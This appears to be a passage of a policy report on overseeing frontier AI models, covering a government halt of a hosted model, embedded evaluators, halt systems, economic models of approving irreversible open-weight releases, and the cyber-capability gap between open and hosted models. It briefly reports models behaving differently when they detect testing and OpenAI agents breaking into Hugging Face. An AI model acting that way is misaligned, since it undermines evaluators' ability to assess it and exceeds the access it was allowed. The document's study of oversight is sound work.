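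For many of them, that second model could be an open-weight one. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download and promised borderless access. The Japanese company Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, publicly advised customers abroad to use open-weight models to "control their fate". Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) collect these examples in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* and argue that the ban did lasting damage to trust in American AI.

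Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude more than their evidence supports. Z.ai can't have built a model overnight, so the order changed its marketing more than its plans, and marketing doesn't show that customers switched. They also report that Chinese open-weight models now account for about 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. That share was under 2% in late 2024, so most of the growth probably came before June.

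Still, the incentive they describe is real, and it weakens the regulator's control. If a hospital downloads a model because a hosted one might suddenly become unavailable, the government can no longer stop the model the hospital uses. Each arbitrary suspension gives more customers a reason to do the same.

Without standards, outsiders also couldn't tell whether the order was about safety at all. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some observers saw the June order as further punishment. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the order. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that a federal judge struck down the blacklisting in August as a violation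 of the company's constitutional rights, but that was a separate case and doesn't prove what Lutnick's motives were.

But OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners in late June, at the government's request, so Anthropic wasn't the only company under pressure. Anthropic had also spent months warning publicly about the dangers of Mythos. Kahn quotes a security researcher, Peter Girnus, who thought a company that describes its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

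The NRC can act just as abruptly, but it has to allege a violation or a hazard, and the owner can demand a hearing. In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement. Spencer Fane found that the letter included no criteria for doing so and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

Anthropic has started drafting a missing part of this oversight with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. It would score how much a jailbreak lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily others could find the jailbreak. The NRC similarly grades its inspection findings by safety significance. Companies writing their own scale could make it too lenient, but even with this one, both sides in June would have had to argue about the same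 four criteria. Based on Anthropic's tests, the Amazon jailbreak would have scored close to zero for what it added beyond existing tools.

### Records, resident evaluators and a halt system

Most of the NRC's oversight consists of reading records and walking around the plant. Developers of hosted models have begun to set up rough equivalents, mostly voluntarily.

Anthropic's classifiers check Fable 5's traffic as it arrives, and the company also reviews past use for signs of abuse. To make this possible, it keeps customers' data for 30 days, a requirement it admits hurts it with customers. The records serve the same purpose as a reactor's instrument readings and repair logs. They may be more complete, since they can include every conversation, but they cover a much shorter period. Investigators at Davis-Besse could trace the corrosion back about four years. Someone who learned in October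 of an attack planned with Fable 5 in July might find that the relevant conversations had been deleted.

Anthropic itself reviews how its models are used. It has promised to tell the government about malicious activity and significant jailbreaks, but it makes the first judgement about what is malicious or significant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) similarly relies on nuclear plant owners to report problems, but it can demand answers under oath, and prosecutors can charge people who lie.

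Evaluators who work inside the company could notice what it overlooks or prefers not to report. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) sets out why a single test of the finished model isn't enough. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, points out that a model can do damage inside the company long before its release. It gives the example of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. And a model may behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it. (Apollo is trying to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it has an interest in the answer.)

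METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested a broader review in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October, Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff members desks, company equipment and access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. The evaluators can look at that material and tell the public their conclusions.

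METR's six employees at Anthropic outnumber the two resident inspectors the NRC keeps at a plant, but their position is much weaker. METR can publish its findings without an Anthropic veto (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive material (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). METR can't stop a release or order a repair. It is there because Anthropic invited it, whereas a plant owner can't send the NRC's inspectors home.

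In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) answers no. Gyges argues that METR has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and that by METR's own admission some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges is right about the authority, but METR takes no payment for its assessments, and it can do some good without the power to give orders. In its review of the four companies, METR included a statement on whether redactions had removed anything important to its conclusions. A developer that tried to use its redaction rights to hide bad news would risk METR saying so publicly, and a developer that ended METR's access would have to explain why.

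The rules for this work are still unsettled. When Anthropic announced a similar partnership with the consultancy Accenture in September, it acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. There was also no settled way to pay for them. Access alone may not achieve much, as at Davis-Besse, where the NRC's own inspector looked at the rust and didn't understand it.

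OpenAI made similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026. Each organisation works within a scope it has agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

OpenAI has also built a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The nearest nuclear equivalent is the emergency shutdown control in a reactor's control room, which the plant's own operators use, on the NRC's orders if necessary. A US agency that wanted OpenAI to use the system against the company's wishes would probably have to resort to a letter like Lutnick's.

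## Weighing the two errors when an approval cannot be undone

Whether the US government was wrong to approve the launch of Fable 5 or wrong to halt the model, it had a way to correct the mistake. A regulator deciding whether to allow the publication of weights can later reverse a wrongful refusal, but not a wrongful approval.

Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, mostly for wild land, drugs and company mergers. They conclude that whether a regulator should refuse when in doubt depends on how hard the approval would be to reverse and whether the regulator can learn anything by waiting.

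### A price on changing one's mind

The most useful model comes from merger control. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) describes a regulator that must decide whether to approve an activity before anyone knows its effects. Its leading example is Facebook's $19 billion purchase of WhatsApp, which American and European authorities approved in 2014. Six years later, the US Federal Trade Commission sued Facebook over a strategy of buying apps that might have become rivals. Authorities can still break up a merged company, but doing so has drawbacks.

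In the model, a firm asks a regulator for permission to start an activity. If the regulator refuses, the effect on society is zero. If it approves, the activity runs for one period, and everyone then learns θ, its true effect on society per period. θ includes the firm's profit and can be positive or negative. The regulator then either lets the activity continue or orders the firm to undo it, which has a reversal cost of k. The time after this decision counts n times as much as the first period, where n reflects how long that time lasts.

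Once the regulator knows θ, it compares the total harm from leaving a harmful activity in place, which is n times the harm per period, with the cost of undoing it, k. It therefore orders a reversal only if θ is below −k/n. With n = 4 and k = 100, for example, it would tolerate any harm smaller than 25 per period, even though it would have refused the activity at the start if it had known θ.

The expected value to society of approving is then:

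W(k) = E[θ] + n · P(θ ≥ −k/n) · E[θ | θ ≥ −k/n] − k · P(θ < −k/n)

The first term, E[θ], is the activity's average effect on society in the first period, whether good or bad. The middle term, which covers the time after that, is the chance that the activity turns out good enough to keep, times its average effect in those cases, times n. The last term is the reversal cost times the chance of incurring it. The regulator should approve if W is above zero.

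Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release has an 80% chance of doing 10 units of good per period and a 20% chance of doing 60 units of harm, and that n = 4. The average effect is 8 − 12 = −4, a net harm.

If reversal is free, the regulator should approve the release anyway. Society loses 4 on average in the first period. After that, the regulator stops the release if it is bad and keeps it if it is good, which is worth 0.8 × 10 × 4 = 32 on average over the remaining four periods. The total is 28. If reversal is impossible, society loses an average of 4 in each of the five periods, so W = −20. The regulator should therefore approve this release under a continuing licence but refuse it under a one-time permission.

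Between these extremes, each unit of reversal cost lowers W by 0.2, because the regulator incurs it one time in five. W reaches zero at k = 140, and above that the regulator should refuse at the outset. At k = 240, undoing a bad release would cost as much as the harm it prevents. Above that, the regulator would leave even a bad release in place, so W stays at −20 however high k goes. Published weights fall in this range because they cannot be recalled.

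Ottaviani and Wickelgren prove more generally that a regulator should never block an activity that does good on average, and should block one that does harm on average only if the reversal cost is above some threshold.

That threshold rises with uncertainty, which matters for a new technology. The less a regulator knows about what a model will do, the more it gains from being able to stop it. Suppose the stakes in the example were larger on both sides, with 30 units of good or 140 of harm at the same odds. The average would still be −4 and an irreversible release would still be worth −20, but a freely reversible one would be worth 92 instead of 28.

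The threshold also depends on how much of the effect comes after the first period. If the later time counted only as much as the first period (n = 1), approval would switch to refusal at k = 20 instead of 140. The power to recall a model is worth much less against harm that arrives quickly, such as a single devastating attack in the first weeks, because most of the damage is done before anyone can recall the model.

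### What waiting is worth

In that model the regulator's only alternative to approving is to refuse for good. A real regulator can also say "not yet".

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied this option in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of wild land that nobody can restore once it is developed. They found that an efficient policy would generally restrict such development to some extent. Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year. The gain from keeping a choice open until more is known is called option value, though the OECD uses the stricter term quasi-option value. It exists only when the decision-maker is uncertain, can't reverse the decision, and can learn something by delaying it.

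Suppose a more promising release has a 90% chance of doing 10 units of good per period and a 10% chance of doing 60 units of harm. The average is +3 per period, so publishing it irreversibly at once is worth 3 × 5 = 15, which is better than refusing it permanently.

Now suppose that the regulator will learn whether the model is good by the end of the first period, even if nobody releases it. A regulator that waits gives up the first period's benefits, then permits the release only if the model is good. That is worth 0.9 × 10 × 4 = 36. Releasing the model at once would also be worthwhile, but waiting is more than twice as valuable.

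Waiting helps here only because of what the regulator learns. If it waited and learned nothing, it would approve one period late and get 12 instead of 15. So the delay lowers the payoff by 3, and the information raises it by 24.

If the model is instead hosted and the regulator can switch it off without loss, launching it at once is worth 3 in the first period and 36 afterwards, or 39 in all, which is more than waiting is worth. The regulator should therefore allow the model to be offered as a service now but require the developer to wait before publishing the weights.

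All of this assumes that information arrives without the release. Ottaviani and Wickelgren assume the opposite, that society learns the truth only if someone undertakes the activity, and they point out that this separates their work from that of Arrow, Fisher and Claude Henry. The choice between the two assumptions matters about as much as reversibility does. This table shows how confident a regulator must be that a release is good before it should approve it at once, using the same payoffs of +10 and −60:

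| | Only release reveals the truth | The truth comes out after one period anyway |
|---|---|---|
| **Reversal is free** | 55% | 86% |
| **Reversal is impossible** | 86% | 97% |

The figure of 86% appears twice because the average effect turns positive at that point. A regulator that can undo an approval without loss, and can learn a model's effects only by releasing it, may approve a release that is only slightly more likely to be good than bad. A regulator that can't undo an approval, and would know the answer in a few months, should be almost certain that the release is good before approving it.

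Open-weight models fall somewhere between the two columns. A developer can learn a good deal about misuse by running the model as a hosted service first, and some more from similar models that are already downloadable. But only publication fully reveals what thousands of strangers will do with altered copies. The regulator doesn't have to learn everything for waiting to be worthwhile. In the example with a 90% chance of a good outcome, waiting is better than immediate publication as long as the delay has more than a one-in-eight chance of revealing the truth.

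*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models two ways for society to learn about a technology together. One is to develop it further, which is risky because development can't be reversed. The other is to let time pass, which has a drawback because people are impatient. Holding back now keeps open the option of stopping later if the technology proves too dangerous. The paper proposes a speed limit that the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in.

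According to the same paper, the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments now seems premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and have taught people a great deal. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a bet with an 80% chance of success usually turns out well, yet in the first example it was still a bad bet if nobody could reverse it. The most powerful of those systems were also hosted, so their developers could have withdrawn them, and their record is therefore little evidence about releases that nobody can withdraw.

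### Testing on a few users first

So far, the regulator has had to choose between releasing the product to everyone in the first period and releasing it to no one. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) lets the regulator choose how many people get the product at first.

In their model, a developer sells an AI system to households. Each user benefits, but using the system also harms everyone else, in proportion to the number of users, and nobody knows how large that harm is. A trial with a limited group may reveal it. Larger trials are more likely to do so, but each additional user improves the odds by less. The best trial size balances the value of what the trial may reveal against the harm expected from each additional user.

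The developer would choose too large a trial, because it bears little of the harm and, by assumption, is more optimistic about that harm than the rest of society. Guerreiro and colleagues show that the usual economic remedy, taxing the developer for the harm it causes, fails here because an optimist expects a small tax bill and releases too much anyway. A tax on expected harm could correct for optimism only if the regulator knew what each developer really believed, and developers could lower their bills by pretending to be pessimists.

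A cap on the number of users avoids this problem because it works whatever the developer believes. The best policy therefore has two stages. If the expected harm is low enough, the regulator permits full release immediately. Otherwise, it caps the first release at the size of a trial, then uses the results to decide whether to permit full release or order a withdrawal. This policy also works when developers could not pay for all the damage they might cause, which is where taxes on realised harm fail.

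In the first example, suppose a trial with a tenth of the users would reliably reveal the truth. The expected loss in the first period would then fall from 4 to 0.4, so approval would be worth 31.6 instead of 28.

Guerreiro and colleagues say that when they first presented their paper, people often found it implausible that firms would hold back a product to learn about its risks to society. The researchers now cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example.

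The paper covers irreversible release in a single paragraph. If nobody can undo the first release, the two stages reduce to a single rule, which is the simplest form of one-time release permission. The regulator permits the release if the expected benefit to users is at least as large as the expected harm to society, and forbids it otherwise.

But they reach this rule by giving the second period no weight. That removes the second chance, but it also removes any later decision that a trial could inform. The assumption therefore excludes an obvious policy for AI, which is to run the trial on a hosted model and then decide whether to release the weights. In the example, this policy is still worth 31.6, while the simple rule would forbid the release and gain nothing.

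The irreversible step needs a single yes or no, as Guerreiro and colleagues find, but their result gives no reason to take that step first. Some dangers appear only after people alter the weights, so the quality of the evidence from a hosted trial depends on how well the trial can substitute for releasing the weights.

### Lenient approval and the power to withdraw

Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018) conclude in *Regulation with Experimentation* that authorisation should be lenient whenever a regulator uses it, which seems to be the opposite of caution.

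In the model, the firm pays for tests before release, and confidence in the product rises or falls as results come in. The firm gives up if confidence falls below one threshold, and the product goes on the market if confidence rises above another. Evidence continues to arrive after release, and the regulator orders the product off the market if confidence drops below a third threshold.

Each threshold has an ideal level, but the regulator doesn't control how long the firm keeps testing. A firm that captures only a small part of the good its product does, as with a vaccine that also protects people who never buy it, will stop testing too early. To keep the firm testing, the regulator makes the reward easier to reach by lowering the bar both for approval and for staying on the market.

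The advice reverses when the firm captures most of the benefit. The firm doesn't bear the harm, so it keeps testing products that it should abandon. Henry and colleagues would then make it liable for damage, which lets the regulator keep both bars at their ideal levels. If liability isn't available, the bars should be stricter than ideal. The general advice to be lenient is therefore too broad, because it depends on either large benefits to outsiders or a working liability system.

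Developers of open-weight models give away much of the value they create, which seems a reason to approve their models leniently, but nobody can withdraw a model once it has been downloaded. Henry and colleagues define authorisation as the power both to approve a product and to withdraw it. Their example of lenient approval is the Boeing 737 MAX, which US authorities cleared after less than two years of tests and later grounded after crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia.

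Their proof assumes that the regulator can withdraw a product after release and will do so if bad news arrives. Every threshold depends on this assumption, and they don't prove a version without it. The incentive behind the result would probably remain, because a lower bar for approval encourages testing whether or not anyone can withdraw the product later. But the ideal level from which the regulator departs would change.

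In the table above, which is only a rough guide, the ideal bar when only release reveals the truth is 55% confidence if reversal is free and 86% if it is impossible. A regulator that took five points off to encourage developers would approve at 50% in the first case and 81% in the second. Both standards are lenient by Henry and colleagues' definition, but the second is much stricter. Their work supports some generosity towards developers who test thoroughly and profit little, but it doesn't support giving an irreversible release the same benefit of the doubt as a reversible one.

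### What the rules do to developers

Developers also respond to the kind of licence they expect, and some of those responses count against continuing oversight.

A developer that fears a later reversal may never start a useful project. Suppose the developer of the release with a 90% chance of doing good earns 1 unit of profit per period either way, and must pay 60 if the regulator reverses its approval. Without review, it would earn 5 in total. Under review, its expected profit is 4.6, but the one-in-ten chance of paying 60 adds an expected cost of 6. It therefore expects to lose 1.4 and doesn't release the model. Society loses a project that would have been worth 33, even after allowing for the reversal cost.

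If the regulator promised never to reverse its approval, the developer would go ahead and society would get 15 instead of nothing. Ottaviani and Wickelgren identify compensation as the best solution. Paying the developer 14 whenever the regulator orders a reversal would just cover the expected loss, and society would keep the full 33.

If the regulator can't pay, it can promise to reverse only the worst cases. Ottaviani and Wickelgren doubt that many regulators could make such a promise believable, since outsiders can see whether a regulator has reversed an approval but can rarely tell what standard it applied. The NRC's backfit rule requires written analyses in an attempt to solve this problem.

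A one-time release permission gives developers this security without any promise. This is an advantage, but in the example, society gets 15 from the irreversible release and 33 from the reversible release with compensation.

The fear of reversal is probably weaker for hosted AI models than for reactors, because switching off a model costs far less than dismantling a plant. But the theoretical model omits what a firm spends before it applies for approval. A developer might not start an expensive training run if it thought a regulator could cut off the revenue soon after launch.

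Firms also have a reason to make their activities harder to reverse. Ottaviani and Wickelgren describe how Facebook began integrating WhatsApp with its own platform, which would make a break-up more expensive. They prove that if the regulator decides each case on its merits afterwards, a firm free to choose the reversal cost will set it higher than is best for society. The firm wants its activity to survive even when the activity does harm, and a high reversal cost makes reversal less likely.

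Suppose the developer in the example could either host the model, a choice it could reverse for free, or publish the weights, and would earn 1 unit per period either way. Hosting would bring the developer 4.6 units on average, and publication would bring it 5. For society, hosting would be worth 39 units and publication 15. The developer would therefore publish to gain 0.4 units, and society would lose 24.

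Publishing a model would reduce profits for most leading AI companies, because competitors could then sell access to it. This keeps many of them from publishing, whatever the regulator does. Companies have a stronger incentive to publish if they make their money elsewhere, for instance by selling chips or cloud computing, or if they have just watched the government halt a competitor's hosted model.

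In the basic model the firm pays the reversal cost itself, so it has some reason to keep that cost down. Ottaviani and Wickelgren add that if others bear part of the cost, the firm will concentrate on raising that part. Publishing weights is close to the extreme case, because it costs the developer almost nothing and everyone else lives with the consequences if the release was a mistake. A regulator that has approved a model as a hosted service therefore has good reason to require a separate approval before the developer publishes the weights. Otherwise the developer could make a reversible permission irreversible on its own.

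Continuing review can also improve a firm's behaviour, because a firm that wants to keep its approval may give up some profit to show that its activity is harmless. Ottaviani and Wickelgren suggest this as a reason for Facebook's limits on forwarding WhatsApp messages, which reduced misinformation. Anthropic's promises to the Commerce Department in June 2026 fit the same pattern. A developer that has published a model's weights faces no further decision by the regulator about that model, though it may want to stay on good terms with the regulator for the next one.

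But a regulator that acts only after launch can discourage firms from looking for problems early. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, in *Regulation and responsible innovation* (2026), study a firm that must divide its resources between developing a product and investigating its harms. If the regulator sets fines and bans efficiently once the product is on sale, the firm spends nothing on investigation. When the likely harm is modest, the regulator tolerates a product whose harm is unknown, so evidence of harm would only bring fines. When the likely harm is large, the regulator bans the product unless the firm can show how harmful it is, and if the firm does show this, fines take all the profit.

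In their model, the regulator can't examine a product before launch. Adding an approval stage would presumably restore some of the incentive, because the firm would need evidence to get its product on the market. This supports some review before launch even for hosted models, which a regulator can stop later.

### What the models leave out

The calculations so far give refusal a value of zero, which assumes that nothing changes after a regulator says no. But another developer, perhaps in another country, may publish a similar model anyway. Suppose an equivalent of the first example's release will appear after one period whatever the regulator decides. Refusal then prevents only the first period's expected loss of 4, instead of 20. For the more promising release, waiting under the same assumption loses 3 and gains nothing, because the good or harm of the later periods will come in any case.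 Waiting has option value only if the regulator can keep the technology from spreading in the meantime.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, examines who is delayed when a regulator or developer withholds a model. A well-funded attacker may be able to steal weights, use a foreign model, or train a copy on a hosted model's answers, but a small hospital's security team probably can't. In Commey's baseline, which uses assumed rates, skilled attackers find an adequate substitute after about 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders after about 1.43 years. After one year, an attacker has a 61% chance of having a substitute and a defender a 50% chance. Publishing the model at the start would therefore have helped defenders more than attackers, if both could use it equally well.

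Commey clearly states the limits of this argument. Casual attackers, who would never look for a substitute, gain almost the full benefit of a release. Commey also counts the impossibility of recall as a separate one-time loss. The model compares four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by publication, publication with safeguards, and publication with minimal restrictions. Each policy is best for some input values, and the results depend strongly on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs. The model is more useful for identifying what a regulator should measure than for deciding which policy to adopt.

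Ottaviani, Wickelgren, Guerreiro and their co-authors also model a regulator that wants the best for everyone and acts correctly once it has the facts. Figueroa and colleagues model a more realistic one, which cares about consumers and ignores firms' profits, and find it too cautious. Regulators can also overlook evidence available to them, as the NRC did at Davis-Besse.

Such failures reduce the value of a continuing licence. In the first example, free reversal made approval worth 28. If the regulator failed to stop half of the bad releases, approval would be worth only 4. If it failed more than about 58% of the time, it would do better to refuse at the start, as it would if it had no power to reverse. Failures after release don't reduce the value of a one-time permission, because that value depends entirely on the first decision.

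That first decision is hardest when the possible harm is rare and very large. Suppose a release does 10 units of good per period, or 1,000 units of harm per period if it turns out to be disastrous. If the chance of disaster is 1%, an irreversible release is worth −0.5 and the regulator should refuse it. If the chance is 0.9%, the release is worth about +4.6 and the regulator should approve it. Nobody can estimate the danger of a new AI model to a tenth of a percentage point. If the regulator could stop the model after the first period without further loss, approval would be worth about 40 in both cases, and the regulator wouldn't need to know which figure was right.

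## What a refusal costs and how much harm it prevents

A regulator that stops a developer from publishing weights prevents less harm if somebody else will soon publish a similar model. In mid-2026, government testers in Britain and the United States estimated that it takes roughly half a year for somebody else to publish a model with similar hacking skills.

### How far open-weight models trail hosted ones

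In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first public estimate of the gap between open-weight and hosted models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The leading open-weight models performed about as well as hosted models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

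AISI gave open-weight and hosted models the same tests, matched each open-weight model with the hosted model whose results were closest, and counted the months between their releases. One set of tests had 70 short tasks, such as attacking a website or working out how a finished program works. A data analyst with little security knowledge could do the easiest tasks, while the hardest required at least ten years' experience. Another test required a model to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert around 20 hours.

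CAISI, the American testing body that examined Fable 5's safeguards, got similar results in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). In a more recent report, from November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party cite an American developer's finding about the newest model from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. The developer found that the model could build complete exploits, meaning working attacks on software flaws, about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

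| Open-weight model | Tester and test | Hosted model it matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Zhipu's newest model, September 2026 | American developer, exploits | Mythos Preview | 5 months |

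AISI has less confidence in its network results than in its short-task results, because it tested fewer networks and because a model may get stuck through poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill. The networks also had no defenders. But AISI didn't tune the open-weight models for the tests, so it probably slightly underestimated their abilities.

A typical gap also doesn't show sudden jumps. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend for hacking skills. In July, the open-weight model Kimi K3 still looked far behind. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on 41 flaws in Chrome's software for running JavaScript. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choosing on the target, while the best American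 models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

Three weeks later Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. In the company's own tests it scored 54.4% on the same benchmark, against 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 78.0% for Mythos 5, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. GLM-5.3's predecessor had scored 24.4%, and Z.ai made the improvement entirely by fine-tuning. A regulator relying on the July results would have had outdated information by mid-August.

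### Marginal risk

Marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond existing models and tools, changes over time. An American company that published a model as capable at hacking as GLM-5.3 would give attackers very little now, because anyone can already download GLM-5.3, but the same release in April would have helped them a great deal.

How much harm refusing a release prevents depends on which alternatives count. Hosted models can be better at hacking than anything downloadable, but their developers filter requests and ban users. The joint test of Kimi K3 measured the American models with those safeguards switched off, which an ordinary attacker can't do. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) describes a hacker who used DeepSeek to break into systems while Western services refused to help. The summary is AI-written and covers one incident, so it is weak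 evidence, but it fits the testers' finding that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. For most attackers, then, the right comparison is with the best model that will do what they ask, which will often be an open-weight one.

If a regulator refuses a release and an equivalent open-weight model later appears elsewhere, the refusal makes a difference only in the months before that model appears. In an invented example, the released model would do 30 units of harm and 20 units of good a month for three years, after which nobody would use it. Refusal would prevent 1,080 units of harm and give up 720 units of good if no equivalent ever appeared, but would prevent only 150 and give up only 100 if one appeared after five months.

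The release is still bad by the same ratio, but the net gain from refusing has fallen from 360 units to 50, so the side effects of refusing matter much more. If each refusal also caused 60 units of loss through lawsuits and reduced trust, refusing would be worthwhile only in the first case.

L also depends on which country refuses. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. L is therefore about zero if an American regulator blocks a model no stronger than GLM-5.3. It might be four to seven months if the regulator blocks the publication of a leading hosted model. L could be longer for a Chinese refusal, because the next-best open-weight developers may be further behind.

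A refusal might also lengthen L. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on distillation, with developers using fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers. If developers can learn that much from answers, they could presumably learn more from the weights.

### What a delay can buy

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai released the weights on 4 September, three weeks after the announcement. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told the reporters Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

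Z.ai planned to use the time to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, and gave selected security partners early access. The safeguards were probably less useful than the early access, since the House committees estimate that anyone can strip them from the published model for a few thousand dollars of computing. Repairs to other people's software last longer. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that Z.ai also published a list of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including parts of Linux. Defenders who search with the model before attackers have it are likely to find many of the flaws that attackers would find.

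But after a flaw is found, somebody still has to write the repair, and every hospital and shop that uses the software has to install it. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview could turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working attack in hours rather than weeks. Once attackers have a model like that, an office that installs updates once a month could be attacked before it installs the repair. Until then, slow updaters are somewhat safer, so delaying the release helps even people who have never heard of the model.

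Refusing a release prevents much less harm if defenders don't use the delay to prepare. In the example above, suppose that harm falls from 30 units a month to 10 once defenders have worked with a model this strong for five months. If they get access to a hosted version at once, they are ready when the equivalent model appears, and refusal still prevents 150 units of harm. Without that access, they start preparing five months later, so the worst period is only postponed and refusal prevents just 50 units. Society gives up 100 units of good either way, so a regulator that refuses a release should make sure defenders can use the hosted model in the meantime.

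All of this concerns software, which people can repair. AISI warns against applying its estimate to other abilities. If a model helped someone make a dangerous virus, a few months would be little time to develop a vaccine, let alone distribute it.

### What a refusal gives up

The clearest benefit of open weights is price. GLM-5.3 scored 60 on a broad index of useful tasks, against 63 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and cost $0.68 per task instead of $2.34. AISI found an even larger difference on hacking tasks that both models always solved. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. (Attackers save money too.)

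Some of this saving comes from competition. Any company with servers can offer an open-weight model, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) argues that this pushes prices towards the cost of computing. But the House committees found that leading Chinese developers were making heavy losses while receiving state support, so part of the saving may come from a subsidy that Beijing could end.

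Without open weights, customers would depend on a few sellers. Three providers account for about 88% of American companies' working use of AI through APIs, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). Its writer works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models.

Some safety research requires the weights themselves, so hosted access can't fully replace their release. AISI says this is true of some of its own work. It also lists privacy and permanence as benefits of release, the latter meaning that no provider can change or withdraw a model once users have downloaded it. Anthropic's customers lacked that protection in June 2026, when they lost access to Fable 5 within hours.

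Governments want independence from foreign suppliers. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) counts 50 government-backed projects outside the United States and China to build large language models. At least 23 of them started from another developer's open weights. The projects disclosed 36 uses of a starting model, including 14 of Meta's Llama and five of Alibaba's Qwen. Saudi Arabia, Greece and Chile all have models built on Llama. Without open weights, they would have had to train a model from scratch or rent one.

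Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) shows how limited this independence can be. In 2025 Malaysia launched what it called sovereign AI, a DeepSeek model running on Huawei chips, and retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure. A country keeps the weights it has downloaded, but it still needs chips, data centres and, before long, a newer model.

These figures show who uses open weights and what they pay. They are weaker evidence of what users would lose from a refusal, because many could switch to an older open model or a hosted one. The loss is largest for users who can't, such as a hospital that isn't allowed to send its records elsewhere.

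### Can a refused release simply come later?

A regulator that wrongly refuses a release in March can still permit it in September, but the developer may have lost its lead by then. The best open models are about six months behind the best hosted ones, so a model that would have led the field in March may be ordinary by September.

Customers may also have chosen an alternative by then. After the government ordered Anthropic to restrict its models, the technology policy expert Saif Khan predicted in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) that much of the world would, at the margin, prefer Chinese open-weight models. The usual cautionary example is Huawei, whose cheap network equipment spread through rural America before Congress paid to remove it. Sharma reports that Congress first set aside $1.9 billion, that approved costs then grew to $4.98 billion, and that the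 work remains unfinished after six years.

Models are easier to replace than radio masts. Sharma calls today's dependence shallow because a ministry that can retrain on an American model next quarter can still choose another supplier. The House committees are more pessimistic, since companies rename and adapt models until nobody knows where they came from, but they still expect replacing one to take months of work, not years. One mistaken refusal is therefore unlikely to lose a market. But if a regulator refused every strong American release for several years, engineers would learn other tools and build on other models, and a later change of policy might not bring them back.

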